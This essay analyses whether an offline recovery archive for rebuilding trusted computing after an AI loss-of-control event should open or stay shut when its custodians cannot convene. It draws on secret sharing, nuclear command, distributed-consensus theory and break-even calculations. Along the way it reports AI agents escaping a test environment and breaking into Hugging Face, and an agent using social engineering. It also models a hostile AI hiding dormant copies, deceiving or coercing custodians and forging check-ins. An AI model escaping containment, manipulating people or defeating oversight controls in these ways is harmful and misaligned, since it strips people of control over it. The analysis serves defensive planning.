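# Whether a recovery archive should open or stay shut when its custodians cannot convene

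## The archive, its custodians and the two defaults

A recovery archive is an offline store of known-good software, hardware and documentation from which people could rebuild trustworthy computing after a hostile AI has compromised the rest. "Known-good" means someone checked the contents before the compromise and nobody has been able to alter them since. The archive stays locked in ordinary times and opens when enough of its custodians agree. Each custodian holds one of the approvals, or one share of a key, needed to open it. The quorum is the number who must agree, written as k of n custodians.

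A disaster bad enough to make the archive necessary may also kill the custodians, cut them off or silence them. Whoever drafts the archive's charter therefore has to decide beforehand what happens if no quorum can form. A default-closed rule keeps the archive shut, while a default-open rule makes it accessible to named people or to anyone. Few authors have written about such archives directly, so most of the evidence on which rule is better comes from related fields: cryptography, distributed computing, nuclear command, the management of the internet's most important keys, and emergency government.

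### Why survivors would need one

The archive would have to cover every layer of a working computer: operating systems, firmware, compilers (programs that turn source code into software a machine can run), some machines that have never joined a network, and paper manuals. It would need compilers because a tampered compiler can pass its tampering on to everything built with it, so nobody can safely clean a suspect machine with its own tools.

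The archive is meant for recovery from loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". An archive is useful only when regaining control is extremely difficult but possible, since clean software will not help if it is impossible and ordinary backups will do if it is easy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a looser definition that counts any situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which would include much ordinary unreliability. A recovery archive is a response to active loss of control, where a system works against oversight. Both works distinguish this from passive loss of control, where people hand over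 so many decisions that oversight withers.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it implausible, and others take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Then in July agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing. Alan Woodward, an expert whom Scientific American interviewed, said the agent had pursued a test objective much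 further than anyone intended but was not "really running amok". *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy institute, put this and two other incidents at Level 2 of IST's five-level scale. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Level 5 as the point where corrective measures no longer work. The summer's events therefore fell well short of the disaster an archive is for, but the delay in detection still matters because custodians cannot convene over an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

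People would still need clean equipment after stopping a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which cuts off the data centres, networks and power that the AI depends on, and threat neutralisation, which removes the AI before anyone restores them. The second step may be harder, because a contained AI could have left dormant copies on consumer devices, and it could become active again if people relax containment while those copies survive. Gruetzemacher judges that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat is gone, but that anyone is unlikely to do it unless the damage is already close to existential. The strongest reason for keeping an archive is that the factories and design files needed to produce replacement equipment depend on the machines under suspicion.

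### What the published response plans cover

Published plans concentrate on detecting an incident and stopping it. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in which Somani, Friedman and colleagues make recommendations on detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and they want developers to set escalation protocols and rehearse them. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. None of the recommendations in the study's summary concerns a recovery archive or gives anyone authority to open one.

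Gruetzemacher devotes a section to recovery and lists what matters most to restore (governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains), but again includes no store of trusted software or people to keep it. Elsewhere, the framework includes a proposal to require dual control, with physical credentials, to restart large power systems after an emergency shutdown, which is in effect a small quorum. Gruetzemacher also suggests that the gravest incidents may need a protocol that defaults to shutdown without further orders if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure controls. An archive needs a default rule of this sort, but a shutdown takes resources away from the AI, while opening an archive might supply some.

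Governments have moved in the same direction. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes US bills from 2026 that would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, or would set standards for controlling AI agents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

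AI companies privately rehearse catastrophic incidents, according to an Axios story relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council recommended a response. In such an exercise the committee can meet, whereas the archive's problem arises when the people with authority cannot.

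### Splitting a key among custodians

Physical locks are a poor way to enforce a quorum. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir instead divides a secret number, such as the key that decrypts an archive, into n shares so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

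Suppose the secret in a two-of-three scheme is 5. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line y = 5 + 3x, counting modulo 11 (so 0 follows 10). The shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. Two custodians who meet know two points, which fix the line, so they can calculate its height at x = 0 and recover the 5. A custodian alone knows one point. Exactly one line passes through that point for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so all eleven remain equally likely. For a larger quorum of k custodians, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to fix. *Timed Secret Sharing*, by Kavousi, Abadi and Jovanovic, gives the modern names for the two guarantees: correctness (a quorum always recovers the secret) and security (a smaller group learns nothing).

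An archive with nine custodians, of whom five must approve, fits a pattern that Shamir recommends, n = 2k − 1. The key survives the destruction of any four shares, and it stays secret even if a thief steals four of the remaining five. The dealer can also issue new shares of the same key from time to time, so that shares stolen in different years cannot be combined.

If secret sharing is used so that the key exists only as shares, four custodians who all agree, and who have the guards on their side, still cannot decrypt anything. The archive therefore stays shut unless someone has arranged otherwise, which drafters of a charter could easily miss. A body of cryptographers learned this when it could not recover the result of an election because one key was lost. A default-open rule needs a second route to the key, which an attacker can also target. If the quorum is only a procedure, such as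 guards unlocking a vault on receipt of five signatures, people can break it, for good reasons or bad ones. An archive that holds hardware as well as software will probably need both kinds of protection.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished a program's safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from its liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For an archive, safety means that it never opens when it should not, and liveness means that it eventually opens when it should. Opening when it should not may give the attacker the survivors' last clean tools, while failing to open when it should leaves the survivors without them.

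Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it begins with a finite stretch that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite stretch can be continued so that the whole run satisfies the property. A safety violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone, whereas a liveness violation has no such moment. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of an archive will generally contain some of each.

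Formal liveness is weaker than what survivors need, because it requires only that the archive open eventually, even if that takes two hundred years. A promise to open within ninety days of a genuine need is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's test, because if the archive is still shut on day ninety-one, the promise has failed and nothing later can fix it. A charter that gives a waiting period contains this stricter kind of promise.

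Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, calls a safety property and a liveness property machine closed if every finite history that satisfies the first can continue in a way that satisfies both. Strict closure with nine custodians does not meet this condition. If five custodians die and their shares are lost, nobody has broken the rule that five must approve, but the archive can never open without breaking it. Lamport advises engineers to write machine-closed specifications. A default-open rule is one way to do this, but it permits some openings that the strict rule forbids.

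### To whom the archive opens

A default-closed rule is complete as it stands, but a default-open rule must also specify who gets access. The drafters might name deputies, give access to whoever is present at the site, or release the contents to the public. Public release would also give the contents to the attacker and anyone working for it, knowingly or not.

They must also choose the mechanism. A dead-man's switch acts when custodians stop sending check-ins, which are periodic signals that they are alive and free. A falling threshold lowers the quorum as time passes or as custodians prove absent. Fallback local authority gives people on the spot the power to open the archive.

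Engineers often settle questions like this by asking which state is harmless. Gruetzemacher, for instance, wants an automatic circuit-breaker for AI systems to leave them disconnected if the breaker itself is compromised. A shut archive is harmless only while nobody needs it, so the same reasoning does not establish that an archive should stay shut when its custodians cannot convene.

### Three ways to lose a quorum

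Seen from the vault, every failure looks alike: fewer than five approvals arrive. The causes differ a great deal in what would repair them.

If a custodian has died, their approval is lost for good unless their share survives on paper, where a successor or a thief might find it.

The custodians may be isolated: alive and loyal, but unable to communicate. Time or travel can restore contact. Containment in Gruetzemacher's framework includes shutting down networks, so the survivors' own emergency measures, rather than the attacker, could cut the custodians off from each other when they need to confer.

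Custodians may also be silenced through coercion, detention or deception. The quorum loses one approval when a detained custodian refuses to cooperate, or when an attacker convinces a custodian that there is no emergency and the custodian withholds approval in good faith. A captured custodian is worse, because the attacker controls that person's approval, through deception, coercion or a stolen share, and can withhold or supply it as convenient.

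The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. In one incident that IST graded, a Claude agent used social engineering during a permitted cyber test. Gruetzemacher draws on earlier RAND work to argue that good security engineering would push even a superintelligent system away from dependable technical attacks and towards uncertain methods, such as persuading people. If that is right, stronger technical security around the archive makes its custodians a more attractive target.

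### The arithmetic of blocking and forcing

An attacker must capture k custodians to open the archive, or remove n − k + 1 to keep it shut, since that leaves k − 1, one short of a quorum. The two numbers add up to n + 1 for any k, or ten with nine custodians, so under a fixed quorum, more protection against one attack means less against the other. The table shows three choices of k and the probability that a quorum forms under each, if each custodian is independently reachable with the probability given.

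| Quorum | Captures needed to force | Removals needed to block | Reachable 0.9 | Reachable 0.5 | Reachable 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 | over 99.9% | 91% | 54% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 50% | about 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 95% | 9% | 0.4% |

In practice, blocking an opening is easier than forcing one, even when both require an attacker to target the same number of custodians. An attacker can block by killing, isolating or detaining custodians, but can force an opening only by capturing them. With a fixed quorum, deaths also make closure more likely. If two of the nine custodians die, an attacker still needs to capture five to force an opening, but needs to remove only three more to block it.

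Adding custodians strengthens both protections. With a quorum of seven out of thirteen, an attacker must capture seven custodians to force a quorum or remove seven to block one. But there are more people to vet and find, and a quorum becomes less likely when most custodians are out of reach. If each custodian has a 0.3 chance of being reachable, the chance of a quorum falls from about 10% to 6%.

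All of these percentages assume that custodians drop out independently, and the most reassuring ones depend most on that assumption. If all nine instead rely on one communications network, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for everybody, each custodian is still reachable 90% of the time, but the chance of having no quorum rises from about 0.1% to 10%. Accidental correlation can even help when reachability is poor. If each custodian is reachable only 30% of the time, a shared network would deliver a quorum 30% of the time instead of 10%. A deliberate attack has no such benefit. The attacker can choose which custodians to remove and can stop at five, since the other four cannot open the archive however easy they are to reach.

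## What a wrongful opening and a wrongful closure cost

How much a charter should protect against forcing and against blocking depends on how bad a wrongful opening and a wrongful closure would each be. Governments with nuclear weapons have argued over a similar pair of errors for decades. Their vocabulary is useful for an archive, although the harms are distributed differently.

### Always and never

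The political scientist Peter Feaver called this difficulty the always/never problem. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes it as the demand that nuclear weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. In an archive, "always" corresponds roughly to liveness and "never" to safety.

Positive control lets crews use nuclear weapons when ordered, and negative control prevents any other use. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, gives examples of negative control: rules that require several people to act together, and the permissive action link, a lock built into a warhead that accepts only a few attempts at the right code. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Someone who has the weapon and enough time can still get past the lock. The two kinds of control tend to work against each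 other. Requiring a code from the capital stops a rogue crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal crew whose radio is dead.

Narang also describes how a nuclear force can fail when orders stop arriving. A force that "fails safe" does not fire, while one that "fails deadly" leaves whoever holds the weapons able to use them. Some governments fear that their force will "fail impotent", meaning that they cannot use it when they most need it. The weapons can stay locked whether a force fails safe or fails impotent, and the difference is whether the country needed them. Similarly, a default-closed archive fails safe if there is no emergency and fails impotent if there is one.

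Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to use a weapon from the physical ability to use it. In most nuclear states, authority sits much higher in the chain of command than ability. With a shared key, a quorum of custodians has both the authority and the ability to open the archive, and no one else has either. Guards outside a vault with an ordinary door are more like a missile crew, because they have the ability to open it but not the authority.

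Positive control also depends on the whole chain from order to action. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a US Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapons. The command measures how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out, but leaves that figure out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. If a missile works with probability 0.90 and its crew receives and acts on the order with probability 0.85, the combined probability is 0.765. People drafting an archive's charter could make the same mistake by counting only the condition of the contents. If five of nine custodians must approve an opening and each is reachable half the time, there is only a 50% chance that the archive can be used when it is needed, even if its contents are perfect.

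### Where an archive differs from a weapon

A nuclear weapon that stays locked kills nobody. Governments want "always" mainly because an enemy who expects retaliation may not attack, so the weapon can be useful without being fired. An archive may also deter attacks a little. Gruetzemacher argues that resilient infrastructure and credible containment plans could deter an AI that was considering a takeover by making the outcome harder to predict. But if the attack comes anyway, the archive is useful only once it is open. Survivors who cannot get clean software may be unable to restart the systems that deliver food and medicine, so a wrongful closure can itself be disastrous.

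A wrongful opening, for its part, is much milder than a wrongful launch. Nobody dies because a stranger has read a compiler's source code.

The timescales differ too. Cold War planners worried that an attack would paralyse the command system within minutes, which pushed them towards launching quickly. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the United States could now reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack. Davis therefore recommends that it stop treating launch under attack as the default and that leaders delegate launch authority in advance only at times of high alert. Waiting lets the proper authority make a better decision, so it is worthwhile whenever the delay does little harm. Custodians of an archive can usually wait hours and probably days, but perhaps not a year.

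The always/never rule also fits the archive poorly at a deeper level, because both "always" and "never" are defined by reference to a valid order. Without one from a legitimate authority, the weapons stay locked. Applied literally to the archive, the rule would keep it shut whenever the custodians lacked a quorum. But the survivors' need for clean software does not depend on whether five particular people managed to approve its release. A quorum of captured custodians could also issue an order that followed every procedure and was still disastrous. The drafters therefore have to compare the harms of wrongful opening and wrongful closure directly.

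### Why anyone would lock up good software

Most of the software in a recovery archive would probably be public already. An attacker learns nothing from an operating system that anyone could have downloaded the year before, so it is fair to ask why the archive should be closed at all.

How much harm a wrongful opening or closure does depends on what the archive holds. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out three security objectives for federal agencies. Confidentiality means that nobody discloses the information without authorisation, integrity that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability that people entitled to it can get it reliably and in time. Agencies rate each objective by the harm that its loss would do, and the ratings can differ sharply. In NIST's examples,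 sensitive investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Sensor readings in a power plant need no confidentiality but rate high for integrity and availability.

As with the sensor readings, it does not matter who reads the known-good software, but it matters a great deal that nobody has changed it and that survivors can get it. The lock is meant to stop people from altering, contaminating or removing the contents.

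The Arctic Code Vault, owned by the code-hosting company GitHub, stores public software but is closed to the public. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* describes a copy of every active public project on the site as of February 2, 2020. The copy holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, stored 250 metres deep in the permafrost of a disused coal mine in Svalbard. Every reel includes a guide that a person can read without a computer. According to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022), the vault later grew to 188 reels and gained a "Tech Tree", a set of works that explain computers and the technologies they depend on. GitHub lists global catastrophe, which it considers unlikely, among its reasons for archiving.

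GitHub's *FAQ* says that the site gives no tours, for security reasons, and that anyone who wants the code should use the copies that partners such as the Internet Archive and Software Heritage keep online. The online copies are readily available and receive programmers' later corrections, while the copy on film can't be changed over a network. GitHub could have both an open store and a closed one because copying public code costs so little.

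The vault would make a poor recovery archive as it stands. GitHub selected projects by recent activity and popularity, without checking the code. The contents may be unaltered since 2020, but nobody has established that they were good then. The film also preserves that year's bugs, and an attacker could learn about many of them from fixes published since. The snapshot left out larger binary files, such as compiled programs, except from projects with at least 250 stars (users' marks of approval). Survivors would therefore have mostly source code, and would need a trustworthy compiler from elsewhere to run it.

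The principle of fail-safe defaults in computer security is a general argument for closure. It holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. A fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains and gets it repaired, whereas a fault in a mechanism that only excludes listed people tends to let in an intruder, perhaps without anyone noticing. This is good advice for a system in daily use. But nobody uses a recovery archive in ordinary times, so a wrongful refusal may first be discovered during the disaster, with nobody left to repair the fault.

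Rehearsals would catch some faults, but probably not the worst ones. Hayes, drawing on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, points out that nobody can fully test a nuclear command system in peacetime. In a war its operators would improvise, and testing this realistically would undermine the controls meant to prevent unauthorised action. Custodians can rehearse a quorum every year, but to test what happens without one, somebody would have to get into the archive without their approval. A charter that made this easy would also make it easier for an attacker to get in.

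### What a wrongful opening can still cost

The most obvious danger is contact with compromised machines. If someone loads the archive's software onto an infected computer, copies made on that computer can no longer be trusted, and if the storage medium is writable, the original may be spoiled too. Film or another medium that a reader cannot overwrite removes much of the risk to the original but does not protect the copies. People who believe they have clean software may also trust a tampered copy more than they would have trusted an ordinary download.

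Some supplies can be used only once. A computer that has never joined a network loses that status the first time it connects, and the archive may hold only a few dozen of them. Survivors who connect them during a false alarm, or in a real emergency before the hostile AI is gone, will not have them later.

A wrongful opening could also expose real secrets, such as signing keys and recovery plans. A signing key is a secret number that a publisher uses to mark software as genuine, and anyone who obtains it can make tampered software pass the survivors' checks. Recovery plans would help an attacker prepare by revealing, for example, which factories people mean to restart first and which versions of a program they will build on. A plan may be worth hiding even if every program it mentions is public. The managers in NIST's power-plant example make a similar judgement when they raise the plant's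 secrecy rating from low to moderate, because disclosing system-level information could do more harm than one would expect from the data alone.

Opening the archive may also reveal its location, since people have to travel there and carry things away. An attacker who had not known the site could then destroy it or watch who comes. News of the opening could also help the attacker. In Gruetzemacher's example, a program monitors news and communications for signs that people are relaxing containment, and revives a dormant copy of the AI when it finds them. A public announcement that recovery had begun would be such a sign.

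These costs are very unevenly spread over the contents.

| Contents | Need for secrecy | Main cost of a wrongful opening | Can survivors replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published software and manuals | None | Tampered copies that people trust | Yes, if another clean copy survives |
| Clean computers and spare parts | Low | Contamination, or use on a false alarm | Not until they can trust factories again |
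| Recovery plans | High | The attacker prepares for them | Yes, by making new plans |
| Signing keys | Very high | Tampered software passes as genuine | Yes, but everyone must learn to trust the new keys |

Under NIST's rules, a system takes the highest rating of anything stored on it. If drafters put signing keys behind the same lock as public software, the whole vault must be kept as secret as the keys, and manuals that could safely have gone to every library in the country stay locked up too. Separate compartments or sites would let drafters set a different default for each kind of content, rather than one for the whole archive.

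### The break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how far the defaults might differ. Suppose that no quorum can form and the charter must either open a compartment or leave it shut. Let p be the probability that opening would help. Let B be the loss that a right opening avoids, and H the loss that a wrongful one causes. On average, opening avoids a loss of p × B and causes a loss of (1 − p) × H. It is the better choice when the first is larger:

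p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If a wrongful opening is nine times as bad as a wrongful closure, H is 9B and the threshold is 9B / 10B, so the compartment should open only if the chance that opening will help is above 90%. If H is one ninth of B, the threshold is 10%, and the compartment should open above that even if opening will probably turn out to be a mistake. Signing keys might need a threshold near 90%, and published software one near 10%.

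The drafters cannot know p precisely, but often they will not need to. If they think it lies between 30% and 70%, they can already decide to keep the keys locked and release the software. They need a more precise estimate for compartments whose threshold falls inside that range. The compartment holding clean computers may well be one of these, since the computers are valuable and cannot be replaced for a while.

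Here p is the probability that the emergency is real and that the contents reach people whom the attacker does not control. The second condition matters because opening can do harm even in a real emergency if the people who get in are working for the attacker, knowingly or not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the emergency is real and, if it is, a 70% chance that the contents reach people outside the attacker's control. Then p is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which is well above the 10% threshold and well below the 90% one.

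The rule treats losses as averages over many cases, but a civilisation may have only one archive and one chance to use it. Drafters can be more cautious about irrecoverable losses by assigning them a larger number, but the result then depends mostly on the number they choose. The attacker can also influence p, for example by causing the silence that triggers the default, so an estimate of p based on accidents will favour opening too much.

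### How delay and surviving copies change the threshold

B is the expected harm from keeping the archive shut for now, which is often less than the harm from keeping it shut permanently. Suppose permanent closure in a real emergency would cause 100 units of harm and a wrongful opening would cause 50. If every custodian is dead and nobody else can open the archive, B is 100 and the threshold for opening is 50 / 150, or 33%. If there is instead an 80% chance that a quorum returns within a month, and a month's delay causes 5 units of harm, B is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 and the threshold rises to 50 / 74, or 68%.

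These numbers illustrate Davis's point about nuclear response, that acting without the proper authority should require stronger evidence when waiting does little harm and the authority may return. The units are invented, and a month's delay could do far more harm than they suggest. Gruetzemacher expects that digital outages lasting only days could severely disrupt supply chains or make them fail completely. After an archive opened, people would still need time to rebuild with what they found, but each day of delay in starting could postpone recovery from such an outage by about a day.

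The longer the custodians are missing, the less likely they usually are to return, so B rises back towards the harm from permanent closure and the threshold drops. B can shrink again after several years if the survivors have found another way to build clean machines, or have lost the people who knew how to use what the archive holds.

Extra copies reduce both B and H, though not always in proportion. If a second archive exists, survivors who find the first one shut lose only the time it takes to reach the other, and if the software in one archive is spoiled, the other still has a copy. Extra copies don't reduce the harm from disclosure, because a secret leaked from one archive is no longer secret in the others.

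Suppose that, with a single archive, staying shut in a real emergency costs 60 (B). A wrongful opening also costs 60 (H), with 50 from spoiling the clean copy and 10 from disclosing secrets, so the threshold for opening is 50%. A second archive might cut B to 6 and the cost of a spoiled copy to 5, while disclosure still costs 10. H is then 15, and the threshold rises to 71%. Without any secrets in the archive, the threshold would be 45% in both cases (50/110 and 5/11). On these numbers, a second archive strengthens the case for keeping secrets locked up. For public software, it leaves the threshold unchanged and makes either mistake about a tenth as costly.

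All of this assumes that the copies do not fail together. If two archives both open by default after the same silence, one false alarm opens both, and the second copy gives no protection against a wrongful opening. GitHub spreads its copies over several organisations and kinds of storage, which is a sensible precaution for a recovery archive too, provided that the copies also have different defaults.

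### Gruetzemacher's two defaults

The break-even rule also helps reconcile two of Gruetzemacher's statements about defaults that seem to conflict. One is that a compromised circuit breaker should default to disconnection. The other is that the most drastic containment, an emergency shutdown of power and production, may have to go ahead when nobody can be reached. That shutdown would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water.

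Both statements make cutting the AI off the default, but they differ in how much harm a false alarm would do. Engineers design circuit breakers to reset quickly, so a needless disconnection is a nuisance, H is small, and a modest suspicion is enough to justify disconnecting. A needless shutdown of the power supply would itself be a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the drastic measures, and wants very confident verification and the highest political approval before anyone uses them. The default to shutdown is for an extreme case, in which the alternative may be the permanent loss of human control and there may be nobody left to give approval. B is then enormous, and waiting is no longer likely to lead to a better decision. A high H raises the threshold for acting by default, but a large enough B can still lower it.

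Gruetzemacher also proposes that a containment measure is justified only once an incident does roughly as much damage as the measure would. This follows from the break-even rule when the measure does the same damage whether or not the threat is real. Call that damage C, and call the loss the measure averts in a real emergency G. A wrongful use does damage C, so H is C. A correct use averts G but still does damage C, so B is G − C. The threshold H / (H + B) is then C / G. Someone certain of the threat should act once G exceeds C, and someone who thinks it 50% likely should wait until G is at least twice C.

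Even when survivors are right to open an archive, they use up single-use supplies and may give away the site. Drafters who count these losses only against wrongful openings will overstate B and set the threshold too low.

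## What silence shows, and how a hostile AI could produce it

The break-even rule needs an estimate of p, the probability that opening would help. Once the custodians have stopped answering, much of the evidence for that estimate is their silence. Timers, falling thresholds and fallback local authority all rely on that silence, but death, isolation or a broken cable can each cause it.

### Dead or merely slow

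Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to make several computers agree while any of them might fail. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers computers, or "processes", that exchange messages with no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs. The processes also have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs. No process can then tell whether another has died or is just very slow, because a delay of any length is consistent with both.

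Fischer and colleagues proved that such a system cannot guarantee agreement if even one process might stop without warning. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and those that keep running must all settle on the same value. A state of the system is undecided if either value could still be chosen. The proof first shows that some starting state is undecided. If every starting state fixed the result, there would be two that led to different results but differed only in the starting value of one process. If that process stayed silent, the others could not distinguish the two states and would have to decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

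The second step is to show that, from any undecided state, the network can deliver any waiting message at some point and still leave the system undecided. If this goes on forever, every message arrives and no process crashes, yet the processes never decide, because the possibility of a crash is enough to keep them waiting.

Unlike these processes, custodians have calendars, but a calendar helps only if someone knows how long a living custodian could be out of touch. Accidental delays have a rough limit, since repair crews fix cables and people come home from hospital. An attacker who controls the channels can extend the delay for as long as that control lasts, which returns the custodians to the situation in the proof. In other ways the proof assumes better conditions than the archive faces, because its network never loses a message and no participant is hostile. Fischer and colleagues add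 that practical solutions remain possible under more realistic assumptions about timing, or with a weaker guarantee.

One practical solution is a failure detector, which keeps a list of processes that it suspects have crashed. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, classify detectors by completeness, which requires them to eventually suspect every crashed process, and accuracy, which limits how often they suspect processes that are still running. In a simple version, each process regularly sends the others an "is-alive" message, much like a custodian's check-in. If the message is late, the receiver adds the sender to its list of suspects. If the message then arrives, the receiver takes the sender off the list and allows more time in future. The false suspicions eventually stop if real delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, but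 otherwise they can recur forever.

The harm from a false suspicion depends on how the system responds to it. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, suspicion is only a hint. The suspected process can still participate fully, and a mistake can delay a decision but cannot produce a wrong one, so it affects liveness but not safety. The Isis system instead expelled any process it suspected, including live ones, and its designers had to set long time limits because each mistake removed a working process. A default-open rule has a worse problem because it treats suspicion as grounds for opening the archive. If the custodians turn out to be alive, the mistake has violated safety, and nobody can take back secrets that have left the vault.

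The encouraging results also do not apply in the situation where an archive needs them. Chandra and Toueg show that a detector that may wrongly suspect everyone for a while before it settles down can support agreement only while a majority of the processes are alive. Without a majority, two groups that cannot reach each other might each conclude that the other is dead, and decide differently. With a quorum of five out of nine, a living majority in contact could open the archive in the ordinary way, so the default matters only when there is no such majority.

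### Thirty days of silence

A calculation shows how much we can learn by waiting. Suppose that, in some period, there is a 1% chance that the custodians are dead, a 1% chance that an attacker has isolated them and a 5% chance of an ordinary outage. In the remaining 93% of cases they are in contact. Suppose also that every outage lasts at least a day, but only one in a hundred lasts thirty days. Assume for now that the attacker can keep them isolated indefinitely.

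Bayes's rule gives the probability of each cause once the silence has lasted thirty days. This probability equals the cause's starting probability times the chance that it would produce a silence that long, divided by the total of these products for all the causes, which here is 0.0205.

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance that silence lasts 30 days | Product | Probability after 1 day | Probability after 30 days |
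|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians dead | 1% | 1 | 0.0100 | 14% | 49% |
| Isolated by an attacker | 1% | 1 | 0.0100 | 14% | 49% |
| Ordinary outage | 5% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 71% | 2% |

The wait has almost ruled out an accident as the cause of the silence, but death and isolation started out equally likely and still are. Waiting a year would not distinguish them, because a year's silence is equally likely under both, so the probability of death can approach 50% but never pass it.

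Waiting does help against a weaker attacker. If the attacker has only a one-in-five chance of keeping everyone isolated for thirty days, the probability that silence means the custodians are dead rises to 80%, and the probability that it means they are isolated falls to 16%. A long timer therefore helps more when the custodians are harder to keep cut off, which depends on how many ways they have of getting in touch.

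The charter can make silence more suspicious, because an attacker who knows about the default has a reason to trigger it. If that raises the starting probability of isolation from 1% to 3%, then after thirty days of silence the probability that the custodians are dead is only 25%, and the probability that they are isolated is 74%.

The table leaves out silence that survivors cause themselves when they shut down networks to contain the AI. Such a shutdown could outlast most accidental outages. If these shutdowns had a starting probability of 0.5% and half of them lasted thirty days, they would account for about 11% of thirty-day silences. In these cases the emergency is real and no attacker is holding the custodians, so opening the archive may do a lot of good.

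Whether any of this should change the decision depends on the compartment. Suppose that opening would help in 80% of cases where the custodians are dead, in 20% where an attacker has isolated them, and never in an ordinary outage. After thirty days p is then about 49%. If someone could establish whether the custodians were dead or isolated, p would move to 80% or 20%. Both figures are above the 10% threshold suggested earlier for published software and below the 90% threshold for signing keys, so the software should come out and the keys should stay locked in either case. The uncertainty matters for something like the clean computers, whose threshold might be around 50%.

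On the first day p is already 14%, which is above 10%, but the threshold is higher then because a quorum will probably return soon.

### Forged check-ins

An attacker may want the archive to stay shut. Under a default-closed rule, it only has to prevent a quorum. Under a default-open rule, it also has to hide the loss of the quorum, which forged check-ins would do.

Suppose the archive opens by default when fewer than five of its nine custodians check in, and five have died. An attacker who can add one forged check-in to the four real ones each time keeps the count at five, so the default never takes effect. The four survivors cannot open the archive themselves, because that takes five real custodians. They are worse off than under a rule that openly keeps the archive shut by default, because people outside may be counting on an opening that will never come.

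Research on failure detectors offers little protection here, because it mostly assumes that processes may crash but do not send false messages. Chandra and Toueg consider it reasonable for a process to stop suspecting another as soon as a reply arrives, since the reply proves that the other had not crashed. When custodians are under attack, a reply does not prove that a custodian is still active, because someone else could have produced it.

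Check-ins are also least informative in a disaster. In ordinary times, hardly any custodians are dead and hardly anyone is forging messages, so a check-in is strong evidence that the custodian is alive. But if a disaster leaves a 50% chance that a custodian has died, and a 50% chance that an attacker would forge check-ins for a dead one, then the probability that the custodian is dead after a check-in arrives is still 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%.

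Drafters can make check-ins harder to forge by adding requirements, such as a fresh answer to an unpredictable question or a visit in person to a witness. But a living custodian is more likely to miss a stricter check-in, and an attacker can more easily prevent one, so false silence becomes more common.

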